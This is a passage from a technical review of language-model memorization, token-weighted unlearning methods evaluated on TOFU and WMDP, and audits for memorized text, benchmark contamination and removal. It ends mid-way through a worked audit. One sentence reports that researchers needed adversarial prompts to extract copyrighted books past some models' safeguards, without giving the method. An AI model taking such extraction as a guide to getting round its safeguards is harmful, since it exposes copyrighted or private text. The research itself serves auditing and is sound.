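These neurons work through layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size just before the model computes its scores. An entropy neuron adds a large amount to the activations in a direction that has almost no effect on the scores. Normalization then shrinks all the activations, including the parts that affect the scores. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order, much as they do at a higher temperature. In the "So long and thanks for" example, halving the four scores lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.35, but "all" remains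 the most likely word.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again, using 100 different extracts. The model became much more confident during the repetition because it could copy. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average over the first 100 tokens, entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Lowering confidence makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the log-loss when the model is confidently wrong.

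The researchers also found neurons that move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in its training data. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble those frequencies.

Two tokens that a model retrieves equally strongly could therefore end up with different probabilities. Two tokens could also end up with the same probability if the model retrieves one more strongly but then lowers its probability. Neurons like these might also contribute to the late fall in probability for facts in GPT-2 Medium, although Haviv and colleagues attribute that fall to prompts with several acceptable answers.

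The experiment controls well for wording, since both halves contain the same tokens. But it tests copying from the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the neurons treat memorized passages differently from other predictable text. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, and the largest model was Llama 2 7B.

### Text with a known level of predictability

Artificial languages let researchers make training text and unseen text equally predictable. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained very small models on such languages.

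One language has six categories of ten words. Each sentence contains one word from each category, with five categories in a fixed order and the sixth at the start or the end. That allows two million (2 × 10⁶) sentences. A model that has learned only the grammar should give each sentence a probability of one in two million, which is a log-loss of 20.93 bits. If it gives training sentences a higher probability, the excess must come from memorization.

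Early in training, log-loss fell towards this level for both training sentences and unseen ones. The smallest model stayed close to that level. The largest model later gave training sentences much higher probabilities, while its predictions on unseen sentences got worse.

In a second language, words from category M always precede words from category N, and words from P always precede words from Q. Each word enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers created artificial words by blending the average embedding of M words with that of P words. Early in training, the model predicted N words after blends closer to M and Q words after blends closer to P. After very long training, the largest model no longer did this. It gave N words a low probability even after the exact average of the M words, although it still usually predicted N words after real M words.

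This experiment is the clearest case here of an internal change that can go unnoticed when predictions are correct. But it compares two stages of training, and an auditor would need to compare two tokens in one finished model. Its largest model also had only four layers and was trained for 500,000 steps on a few thousand short sentences, which is far more repetition than most text gets when a large language model is trained.

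Research on real text still uses older models. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which removes attention heads to suppress recitation, uses Pythia models and GPT-2 XL. Dentan and colleagues say they chose Pythia because they needed the complete training data, which is unavailable even for most open models. Without it, researchers can't count the copies of a passage or confirm that a comparison text is new to the model.

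## Can confidence pick out the tokens to unlearn?

Confidence is a weak guide to which tokens a model should unlearn. In tests on invented biographies, the tokens that carry the information to remove tend to have slightly lower confidence than the tokens around them. But given one token that carries this information and one that doesn't, ranking by low confidence puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Confidence is more useful for deciding when to stop training on a token, because it shows when the model has forgotten it.

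### Gradient ascent and its side effects

Retraining a large model without the forget set usually costs too much, so developers try to change the finished model instead. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the log-loss of each token, while gradient ascent raises it by minimizing

Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's confidence in token i of a text in the forget set.

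Suppose the forget set contains the invented Velmora page. The words to remove are those that only the page could teach, such as "reached", "eleven" and "green". But the sum covers all 24 tokens of the sentence, so gradient ascent also lowers the model's confidence in "sound" after "safe and" and in "rellas" after "umb". The model uses the same weights to complete phrases and words in other texts, so its general fluency suffers. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) use "forget-specific" for tokens that carry the targeted information and "structural" for tokens that a model would produce without it.

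*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that gradient ascent also has no built-in stopping point. Its push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that token. This factor rises from 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 to 0.99 at a confidence of 0.01, so training pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify this as the main cause of the damage to other abilities. They derive the effect from the gradient of log p, which equals the gradient of p divided by p. At a confidence of 0.01, dividing by p makes the gradient 100 times larger.

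Most methods add a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. This helps, but *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes that the gradient-ascent term tends to dominate. Wang and colleagues tested the combination on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. At 5% and 10%, gradient ascent reduced the benchmark's score for general usefulness to zero in both models tested, even with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set.

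A token-weighted loss tries to limit the damage by giving each token its own weight:

loss = retain loss + λ Σ wᵢ log pᵢ

Here λ sets the overall strength of unlearning, and wᵢ sets how much of it applies to token i. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary gradient ascent. Ideally, the weights would be 1 for forget-specific tokens and 0 for structural ones. Most real forget sets don't have token labels, so researchers have tried to calculate the weights from the model's predictions.

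### How the weights work

Wang and colleagues proposed weighted gradient ascent (WGA). *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added an importance weight (Imp) and a combination called SatImp. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy instead, in a method called entropy-guided token weighting (ETW).

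| Method | Weight of token i | Where the weight is highest |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | pᵢ^α | High confidence |
| Imp | 1 − pᵢ | Low confidence |
| SatImp | pᵢ^β₁ × (1 − pᵢ)^β₂ | In between |
| ETW | n × Hᵢ / Σ Hⱼ | High entropy compared with the rest of the answer |

In the last row, Hᵢ is the entropy at position i and n is the number of tokens in the answer. With the common settings α = 5, β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1, the three confidence-based weights are:

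| Method | Confidence 0.99 | Confidence 0.83 | Confidence 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.951 | 0.394 | 0.002 |
| Imp | 0.010 | 0.170 | 0.700 |
| SatImp | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.002 |

SatImp's weight peaks at a token probability of β₁ / (β₁ + β₂), or 5/6. Koh and colleagues state the same peak but print the formula as p^α × (1 − p^α), which would peak at about 0.87. Yang and colleagues' original formula matches the stated peak, so Koh's version is probably a misprint.

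WGA gives more weight to tokens that the model still predicts well, since it has yet to forget those. Imp does the opposite, on the theory that names and facts are harder to predict than grammar. A token with confidence 0.99 gets about 95 times as much weight from WGA as from Imp, while a token with confidence 0.30 gets almost 300 times as much from Imp as from WGA.

Wang and colleagues designed WGA to curb excessive forgetting and compare it to early stopping. Its weight shrinks as confidence falls, so the updates weaken once the model has forgotten a token. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticizes WGA for still not specifying what the model should forget. The strength of the update also depends on gradient ascent's own factor of 1 − p. Multiplying the weight by this factor gives 0.010, 0.067 and 0.002 for the three confidences, the same as SatImp's weights. In practice,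 WGA therefore acts most strongly on tokens with confidence near 0.83.

To develop Imp, Yang and colleagues first marked the important words in TOFU answers by hand, such as university names in an answer about where an author studied. These words tended to have lower confidence than the rest of the answer, so they proposed 1 − p as a substitute for the labels. But they tracked confidence throughout unlearning, apparently in runs that unlearned the labelled words more strongly, so unlearning itself may have caused part of the difference.

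Another weight from Wang and colleagues, TNPO, compares the current confidence with the original model's confidence p₀:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

Before unlearning starts, p equals p₀ and every token has a weight of 1, so TNPO can't initially identify forget-specific tokens, though it can reduce each token's weight as the model forgets that token.

ETW weights tokens by entropy, which depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the alternatives. Confidence leaves this out. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token with confidence 0.83 can have an entropy anywhere from 0.66 bits, if one alternative takes all the remaining probability, to 3.31 bits, if the rest is spread evenly. ETW then divides each token's entropy by the average for the answer. If a four-token answer has entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6 bits, the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2.

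### Why memorized answers are hard to sort

The first table of weights spans a wide range of confidence, but a model's confidence on a forget set it has memorized falls in only a small part of that range. Koh and colleagues report that before unlearning, the informative tokens in TOFU answers had an average confidence of 0.957 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.985 in the 3-billion-parameter version. Structural tokens can't be much higher, because confidence can't exceed 1.

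The Velmora sentence shows the effect. All 24 confidences are between 0.96 and 0.99, so WGA's weights range only from 0.82 to 0.95. Imp gives "eleven" a weight of 0.03, the same as the comma before "with", and gives "with" 0.04. "Green" and "Australia" both get 0.02. Training on the page raised the model's confidence in the distinctive words until it matched its confidence in the predictable ones. A comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the page would separate the two kinds of word.

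Entropy has the same limitation, since it is low wherever the model is nearly certain. ETW divides by the total, which can turn small differences into large weights, but this helps only if the differences are in the right direction. In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) acknowledge that models may predict deeply memorized facts with low entropy, which is one reason they combine entropy with another signal.

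Any remaining separation must come from imperfect memorization. For example, the model's confidence may reach only 0.94 on a rare surname but 0.999 on "the". Further training on the same answers could well shrink such differences, so a weighting method that works on a lightly fine-tuned model may fail on text repeated many times in training.

### Direct tests on TOFU

Two research groups tested whether the weights identify the right tokens, using the 10% split of TOFU and labels for the informative parts of each answer. The table shows each weight's AUROC for ranking informative tokens above structural ones.

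| Weight | Koh and colleagues, human labels | Koh and colleagues, automatic labels | Yüce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Chance or worse | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| TNPO | Chance or worse | 0.51 | – |
| Imp | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Entropy | At least 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Nouns only | – | – | 0.67–0.68 |
| Auxiliary models or a probability threshold | – | – | 0.54–0.63 |
| Learned scorer (ATWU) | – | – | 0.75 |

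WGA and Imp rank the same tokens in exactly opposite orders, so their scores must add up to 1 (here 0.46 and 0.54), and WGA's poor result adds no evidence to Imp's good one. The groups therefore agree closely that high confidence picks out the wrong tokens and that low confidence picks out the right ones about two times in three. Selecting every noun works equally well and requires no probabilities.

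Koh and colleagues found that entropy beat every other weight by at least 0.06, but Yüce and colleagues found that it performed the same as Imp.

Differences in the labels may explain part of the disagreement. Yüce and colleagues used labels from Xiangyu Zhou and colleagues, who had a language model annotate the answers. Koh and colleagues used human labels from Yang and colleagues, whose four reviewers accepted a token's label if at least half of them agreed. These human labels can be broad, and in an answer about advice for aspiring writers they include "draw lessons from" and "own experiences". The published file also ran the labelled words together without spaces, so Koh and colleagues reconstructed the phrases with rules and corrected some by hand.

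Labels can change the result. When Koh and colleagues replaced the human labels with short phrases extracted by a fine-tuned model, Imp dropped from 0.66 to 0.54 and entropy to 0.58, although the weights stayed the same.

How tokens are ranked may also matter. Yüce and colleagues ranked tokens within each answer and averaged the results, while Koh and colleagues appear to have pooled the tokens from all answers into one ranking. In a pooled ranking, even the function words in a poorly learned answer can have a higher Imp weight than the key facts in a well-learned one. ETW largely avoids this by dividing by each answer's total, which doesn't change the order within an answer. Some of ETW's lead could therefore come from the division, and that part would disappear in the test by Yüce and colleagues.

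### Judging tokens by the damage to other text

The learned scorer belongs to alternating token-weighted unlearning (ATWU), which Yüce and colleagues built on a criterion called retain conflict. A token is forget-specific if the model can stop predicting it without getting worse on the retain set. The retain conflict of token i is

κᵢ = min [(R − R*) + (fᵢ − f_min)]

R is the model's loss on the retain set, and R* is its lowest possible value. fᵢ is the forget loss on the token, and f_min is its lowest possible value. The minimum is over all settings of the model's weights, so κᵢ is the smallest combined amount by which the two losses must exceed their lowest values when one model has to forget the token and keep everything else.

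For example, one TOFU answer says that an author's father was an optometrist. A model might be able to forget "Optometrist" in that answer at a cost of only 0.01 on the retain set. Forgetting "was" after "her father" would disrupt many other biographies, and the best compromise might cost 2. (Both costs are invented.)

Calculating κ directly would require a separate optimization for every token. Yüce and colleagues prove that training with the weighted loss can identify the forget-specific tokens without this step if it optimizes the choice of tokens and the model together and two conditions hold. Every structural token must have a higher retain conflict than all the forget-specific tokens combined, and the method must not select more tokens than there are forget-specific ones. Ordinary language may meet these conditions only approximately, and the true number of forget-specific tokens is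 usually unknown.

ATWU uses a small scorer that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Every token's score starts at 0.5. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the scorer, with a penalty that keeps the average score near a chosen level.

Yüce and colleagues also used this scorer to show how memorization makes informative tokens harder to identify. When they trained it on labelled tokens, it learned to recognize the informative ones after about a fifth of a pass through the data, so the model's activations contain the necessary information. Without labels, the scorer worked on a model fine-tuned only on the retain set but failed on the model that had memorized the forget set, because that model's near-perfect predictions gave it too little to learn from. ATWU avoids this problem because unlearning gradually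 moves the model away from its memorized state. That change may also give the scorer an advantage in the AUROC comparison, since simple weights can be calculated before unlearning begins.

The criterion's reliability depends on what the retain set covers. If no retained text mentions Canberra, the model can lose "Australia" after "Canberra" without any measured harm, and the scorer could wrongly score general geography as part of the Velmora page. Small forget sets are also a problem because they give the scorer few examples to learn from. When only 1% of TOFU was to be unlearned from Llama 3.2 1B, ATWU scored 29.5 for overall unlearning quality, while Direct Preference Optimization without token weights scored 72.2.

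### Better tokens or a better loss?

That measure of unlearning quality runs from 0 to 100. Yüce and colleagues ask the model several paraphrases of each question, with and without other questions and answers in the prompt, and have a language model judge the replies. The measure is the percentage reduction in the worst-case judge score on the forget set, minus the percentage loss of quality on the retain set. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of 440 judgements.

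The researchers tested token weights and losses separately on the 10% split with Llama 3.2 1B. The plain loss is ordinary gradient ascent, and the saturated loss is WGA, whose updates shrink as confidence falls.

| Choice of tokens | Plain loss | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| ATWU's learned scores | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Perfect labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Perfect labels with the plain loss added about 15 points, and the saturated loss without token selection added about 17. Combining perfect labels with the saturated loss added 61. Each score comes from a single run, so the 2-point difference between the first two may be chance, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to noise.

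The plain loss probably makes poor use of good labels because its push on a token never fades, so developers have to keep the forget term weak to protect the rest of the model. The settings chosen by automatic tuning fit this explanation. The best strength for the forget term was 0.12 for plain gradient ascent and 1.16 for WGA, with almost the same weight on the retain set.

ATWU modifies the saturated loss so that tokens with uncertain scores are pushed less strongly. This raised the result with learned scores from 58.5 to 78.1, much closer to the 86.2 for perfect labels. On the same test, SatImp reached 60.7 and ETW reached 39.4. SatImp includes the saturated factor, whereas ETW used the plain loss and did about as well as perfect labels with that loss. A fairer comparison would combine entropy weights with the saturated loss.

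Koh and colleagues ranked the methods the opposite way. In their tests of the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on the 10% split, ETW and the sequence-level method NPO produced outputs statistically indistinguishable from those of a model retrained without the forget set, but no other method did, including SatImp and WGA. The two research groups measured different things, and a model can resemble the retrained one on average yet still reveal some answers when someone rephrases the question.

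Tuning also affects these rankings. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations and doesn't select tokens, did poorly in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, but it scored 85.9 after Yüce and colleagues tuned it thoroughly on Llama 3.1 8B. Only ATWU (91.7) and JensUn (88.3) scored higher. JensUn doesn't select tokens either, but it made the model's writing far more repetitive. Selecting tokens by confidence is therefore not enough for good unlearning, and it isn't always necessary.

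### Using a second model or a masked question

Auxiliary models offer a more direct way to separate specific content from predictable text. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, train two assistant models, for example one on all the data and one on the retain set. They select a token if the difference between its two probabilities exceeds a threshold:

|p_full − p_retain| > γ

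For the Velmora sentence, the difference is 0.96 for "eleven" and "green", 0.03 for "Australia" and 0 for "sound". A threshold of 0.5 would select the right words, even though "green" and "Australia" have the same confidence in the original model. Wan and colleagues then apply the forget loss to five tokens around each selected token to remove the whole phrase. Around "eleven", this would also include the preceding comma and "with".

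Selective unlearning had a modest benefit in their experiments. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, the original model scored 0.55 for knowledge of the retained articles. Gradient ascent with a retain term reduced this score to 0.17, and selective unlearning reduced it to 0.19 or 0.20. These methods removed nearly all knowledge of the forgotten articles. Some other methods scored up to 0.30 on the retained articles but left much more knowledge of the forgotten ones.

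In the AUROC tests by Yüce and colleagues, auxiliary models did worse than Imp. This is surprising because the auxiliary method compares models trained with and without the text. One possible reason is that the labels mark facts, while the models also differ in how well they predict wording. If only the forget set says that an author "predominantly wrote in the genre of" something, a model not trained on it may fail to predict "predominantly", which the labels count as structural.

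The computing resources needed depend on the type of assistant model. Wan and colleagues used simple models of about 20 megabytes that count short word sequences, as well as fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. The simple models gave better results overall. But for text learned in pretraining, a large assistant trained only on retained data would be nearly the same as the retrained model that unlearning is meant to replace.

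Wu and Zhou change the prompt instead of using a second model. They mask all the nouns in the question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token shifts. Each token's importance score is 70% this shift and 30% entropy, after scaling both to the same range. They then either unlearn only the highest-scoring tokens or use the scores as weights.

Suppose the question asks about the professions of Carmen Montenegro's parents, and masking her name reduces the model's confidence in "Optometrist" from 0.95 to 0.001, a shift of 9.9 bits. Its confidence in the word "her" might fall from 0.99 to 0.97, a shift of only 0.03 bits. The test can therefore identify a fact that the model predicts with near certainty, which entropy alone would miss.

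But masking also removes words that the model would otherwise copy, so a token can depend heavily on the question without containing the information to remove. TOFU answers often repeat the author's name from the question, so "Carmen" at the start of the answer should also show a large shift, even though it only repeats information already in the question.

### When other data predict the target

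A low probability isn't always the right goal. Koh and colleagues compared the average confidence in informative tokens before and after unlearning with that of a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Model | Forget 10% | Forget 5% | Forget 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Fine-tuned without the forget set | 0.415 | 0.384 | 0.399 |
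| Gradient ascent | 0.578 | 0.309 | 0.339 |
| WGA | 0.422 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| SatImp | 0.499 | 0.444 | 0.472 |
| ETW | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.418 |

The model that never trained on the forget set still gave the informative tokens a confidence of about 0.4. Some of these tokens only complete a word, and others follow from earlier in the answer or from patterns in the other biographies. At 5% and 1%, gradient ascent pushed confidence below that model's level, so it removed more than leaving out the forget set would have.

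ETW came closest, with a mean gap of 3.3% across the three splits, compared with 18.0% for both WGA and SatImp. On the 3-billion-parameter model, its gap was 9.0%. But averages can match even when individual tokens don't. Two tokens at 0.80 and 0.03 have the same average as two at 0.415, but the first pair may include a fact the model still reveals.

Which tokens to unlearn depends on the developer's goal. Wang and colleagues distinguish influence removal, which aims for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set, from full removal, which aims to erase the knowledge wherever it came from. For influence removal, confidence in "Australia" should fall from 0.98 to about 0.95 and no further. A model can meet this goal and still reproduce a deleted text. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models retrained without exact copies of the deleted sequences still completed about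 40% of them.

Full removal requires unlearning tokens that other data also support. Methods based on retain conflict or auxiliary models tend to give those tokens little weight, because the retain set helps predict them. Prior-aware memorization, which discounts text that is likely after many prefixes, would tend to do the same if used to set token weights.

This overlap may explain why token weights help less with dangerous knowledge than with fictitious authors. Koh and colleagues tested several methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. They adjusted each method until the model had lost a large share of its general knowledge, with accuracy on the MMLU test falling from 45% to about 35%. With these settings, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions dropped from 53.0% to 39.8% with plain gradient ascent, 40.6% with SatImp, 38.7%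 with WGA and 36.5% with ETW. The best weighting, ETW, lowered accuracy by about three percentage points more than no weighting.

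## What can an auditor conclude from token confidence?

High token confidence on a long passage can be strong evidence that a model has memorized it, when comparable unseen text scores far lower. Low confidence can't prove that the model hasn't memorized the passage, because it shows only that one test found no memorization. It is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark was absent from the training data, and even weaker evidence that a developer has removed a text.

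### Does the model hold this text?

An auditor can check whether a model has memorized a copyrighted or private text by comparing the probability of a 50-token suffix from it with the probability of similar text written after the model's training cutoff. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities and enough comparable unseen text. If the comparison text is well chosen, false alarms are rare, so the more likely error is missing memorized text. Cooper and colleagues stress that a score below the threshold is not evidence against memorization, because another prompt or scoring method might reveal it.

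Tests that look only at generated text miss many passages that the model comes close to reproducing. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) gave Pythia 6.9B the true text before each token of a 10-token suffix and counted the suffix tokens that were not the model's top choice. In 10.5% of training passages, every token was the top choice, so greedy decoding would reproduce the suffix. In another 18.7%, all but one or two tokens were the top choice, and a more generic word may narrowly outrank the right one at the remaining positions.

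To recover such passages, they score each candidate token by comparing the model's confidence p with the confidence r of a much smaller model:

score = 2p / (1.5r + 0.5)

Suppose the large model gives "several" a probability of 0.45 and "eleven" 0.40, while the small model gives them 0.40 and 0.01. "Several" scores 0.82 and "eleven" scores 1.55, so the method picks "eleven". The method recovered some passages in which greedy decoding got one or two tokens wrong.

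Chen and Shokri call the remaining 89.5% of passages partially memorized. That label is too broad, because any fluent model predicts many tokens of an unfamiliar text correctly, and 10-token suffixes produced many false alarms in OLMo 2. Without the same count for unseen text, we can't tell how much of the 18.7% is memorization.

A model can also store a passage that it doesn't currently reproduce. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied complex passages that they found only once in the training data. They gave saved versions of Pythia 1B the first 32 tokens of each passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 generated tokens into the original text. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at training step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, apparently without the model seeing them again.

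The researchers then added a little random noise to the earlier version's weights and generated the continuation again. They did this 200 times for each passage and kept the best result. This recovered many of the latent passages, but not passages that the model had never memorized or had not yet trained on. Drawing 200 samples at each of four temperatures did not reliably recover the latent passages.

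Token confidence did better than sampling here, since log-loss was much lower on the latent passages than on the others. An auditor should therefore measure the probability of the true text and also check what the model generates. The claim about single exposure is less secure. The published examples include an automatic reply from an Ubuntu help channel and a blog disclaimer, which probably circulate in many versions. The researchers counted a passage as repeated only if it shared at least 30 tokens with another.

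### What does a clean verbatim test prove?

Apertus is a pair of open Swiss models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose developers tried to prevent verbatim recall. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that training used a version of the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the log-loss. Whether a token is skipped depends on a formula applied to the 50 tokens before it, so exact copies of a passage have the same gaps. If the model starts to reproduce the passage, at each gap it has to predict a token it wasn't trained to predict there, and its output can diverge from the original.

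The developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, into the training data up to 128 times. They then scored 500-token continuations by how much of the original text appeared in the same order. With greedy decoding, the larger model averaged 0.178 on passages it had not trained on and 0.188 on those inserted 128 times. Greedy decoding often produced repetitive loops, which could have hidden memorization, but random sampling gave similar scores of 0.175 and 0.180.

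Only 22 of 10,672 passages scored 0.7 or higher. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that also appear elsewhere in the training data. Line breaks often differ between copies, and this changes which tokens the formula skips, so a token skipped in one copy can be included in another.

These results are good evidence that Apertus rarely recites text that appeared in its training data only as exact copies. They are weaker evidence about what its weights store, because the developers scored generated text, not token probabilities. Suppose training skips one token in 50, and a model gives the skipped tokens a probability of 0.2 and all others 0.99. The model then gives a 500-token suffix a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, even though it predicts 98% of the tokens almost perfectly. An auditor could detect this pattern by feeding the model the true text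 and checking its confidence in each token.

### Did the model train on this benchmark?

If a model trained on a benchmark's questions, which researchers call contamination, its score may overstate its ability. An auditor looking for contamination needs evidence of exposure to the questions, and a model can benefit from exposure without memorizing any question word for word.

Confidence-based tests can work well when someone has fine-tuned a small model on the benchmark. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) compares three methods on Pythia 410M under 27 conditions. Perplexity, which is based on average log-loss, exceeded 55% accuracy in 26 conditions, Min-K% did so in 25, and CDD, which uses only generated text, did so in 7. In one test with school mathematics problems, perplexity was 75% accurate at the lowest contamination level, while CDD was at chance (50%).

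Contamination during pretraining is harder to detect, especially when the training data contains only a few copies of each question, as in the *Hubble* experiments. Min-K% and Min-K%++ are also less reliable on paraphrased questions, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

An auditor who scores only a benchmark's published questions could miss contamination from fine-tuning in a reasoning model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that question tokens are unsuitable for detecting it and that response tokens work better. This is probably because fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the responses and not the questions.

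An auditor is more likely to miss contamination than to raise a false alarm when the model trained on few copies of the benchmark or on paraphrases of it. False alarms become more likely when the comparison text differs from the benchmark in age or style, as in WikiMIA. A detector's average performance can hide the risk of false alarms. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that two detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at low false-positive rates, which matter most before anyone accuses a developer of cheating.

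An auditor can test for exposure without outside controls by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in different orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the benchmark file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than a shuffled order. For such a model, the chance that the published order gets a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100.

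When the training data is public, an auditor can search it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search that splits each question into overlapping 50-character stretches and measures what share of them occurs in the data. A match is direct evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much the model learned from the matching text.

### Has the developer removed this text?

Token confidence can provide evidence that a text was not removed from a model, but it cannot prove that removal succeeded. If the model still assigns a distinctive passage a far higher probability than comparable unseen text, it probably still stores that passage. The more likely mistake is to conclude that a text is gone when the model still stores it but no longer reproduces it.

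Lowering the probability of a single token can cause this error. Suppose a model gives one token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.98 and each of the other 49 a probability of 0.99, so the extraction probability is 0.60. If unlearning lowers the 0.98 to 0.001 and leaves the rest alone, the extraction probability falls to 0.0006, below the 0.1% threshold. The model has still memorized almost the entire passage, and a prefix that includes the affected token would reveal it.

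Later training can make memorized text easier to extract. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on some books made it possible to extract other copyrighted books from the original training data. But post-training can also hide memorized text, so a chat model's low confidence on a passage is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

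A stronger test requires access to the weights. The auditor can try several prefixes, add random noise to the weights and fine-tune the model on unrelated text, then do the same with control passages. If the target text reappears and the controls do not, the model almost certainly still stored the text after the attempted removal. If nothing reappears, the auditor can report only that these tests did not recover the text.

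An auditor can make the opposite error when other documents contain the same text. High confidence then doesn't prove that the developer failed to remove a particular document's influence.

### What can an auditor do with limited access?

The available tests depend on what the developer discloses:

| Access | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Search for copies and compare texts known to be in or out of the training data |
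| Weights only | Measure the probability of any text, add noise and fine-tune |
| Some token probabilities | Check tokens that rank near the top |
| Generated text only | Sample repeatedly, ask recall questions and look for hidden marker strings |

According to Chen and Shokri, OpenAI's chat completion API, the interface that lets other programs use its models, returns log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens at each position. This is enough to check for easily extractable passages if an auditor can feed in the true text one token at a time, because a suffix above the 0.1% threshold can contain at most two tokens from outside the top 20. The limit is more serious for weakly memorized text, where many of the correct tokens may rank too low to appear.

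An auditor who can't see the model's token probabilities can estimate a suffix's extraction probability by sampling. If the suffix doesn't appear in 3,000 independent attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its extraction probability is below 0.1%. But this result can't distinguish a memorized passage with a probability of 10^−15 from one that the model has never trained on.

Output filters and refusals also cause false negatives. Lemley and Cooper describe experiments from January 2026 in which researchers needed adversarial prompts to extract books from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. A model that has memorized a book may therefore refuse to reproduce it because of a safeguard.

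Benchmark developers can plan for such audits by putting a random marker string in their files. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses a string of 28 symbols, each from a set of 16, which has about a 2 × 10^−34 chance of occurring at any given position in random text. If a model outputs the string, its training data or prompt contained text from the benchmark. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the benchmark, because a paraphrased copy may not include the string.

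### Extraction probability as legal evidence

US copyright law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper argue that courts will probably apply this functionally, so that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work takes relatively little effort. (Lemley has represented AI developers in copyright cases.)

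Their clearest example of a copy is the first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B, which can generate nearly all of it from a short opening. They state that extraction probabilities exceed 95% throughout the book. That conflicts with the earlier book study, in which less than half of the text reached 50%, but their legal argument doesn't depend on the 95% figure.

Works that take thousands of attempts to extract are harder to classify. Lemley and Cooper argue that a model probably doesn't legally contain a copy of such a work, even though it has memorized the work in the technical sense. If one output in 1,000 matches the work, the other 999 are not stored in the model, so it seems wrong to treat the matching one as stored. They also give the counterargument that the match may have a probability of 0.1% while each alternative has only 0.000001%. Beam search might then return the match on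 the first attempt, so ease of extraction depends on the method as well as the probability.

Courts have reached different conclusions about memorization in weights:

- In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics. That decision is under appeal.
- An English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's images, on different evidence and for a different kind of model.
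- US courts have rejected claims that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything it trained on. As of August 2026, they had not decided whether a memorized work in the weights is a copy.

If the weights contain a copy in the legal sense, every download of an open-weight model makes another. The developer could still argue that the copying is fair use or too trivial to count, so even strong evidence of memorization doesn't establish liability.

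### One audit, step by step

Suppose a museum asks whether an open-weight base model has memorized the museum's web page about the Velmora collection. The figures in this audit are invented.

Before measuring anything, the auditor picks four passages from the page, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and leaves out the copyright notice repeated on every page. Long suffixes help detect memorization. In the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the estimated share of memorized passages was 2.64% with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% with 10-token suffixes.

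For controls, the auditor takes 999 passages of similar prose from pages the museum published after the model's training cutoff and checks them for quotations from older text. One of the four passages being tested is a numbered inventory, so it needs a separate set of 999 inventories from after the cutoff. If the museum had no newer pages, the auditor could use other museums' pages but would have to report that the match was looser.

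The auditor then gives each passage a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

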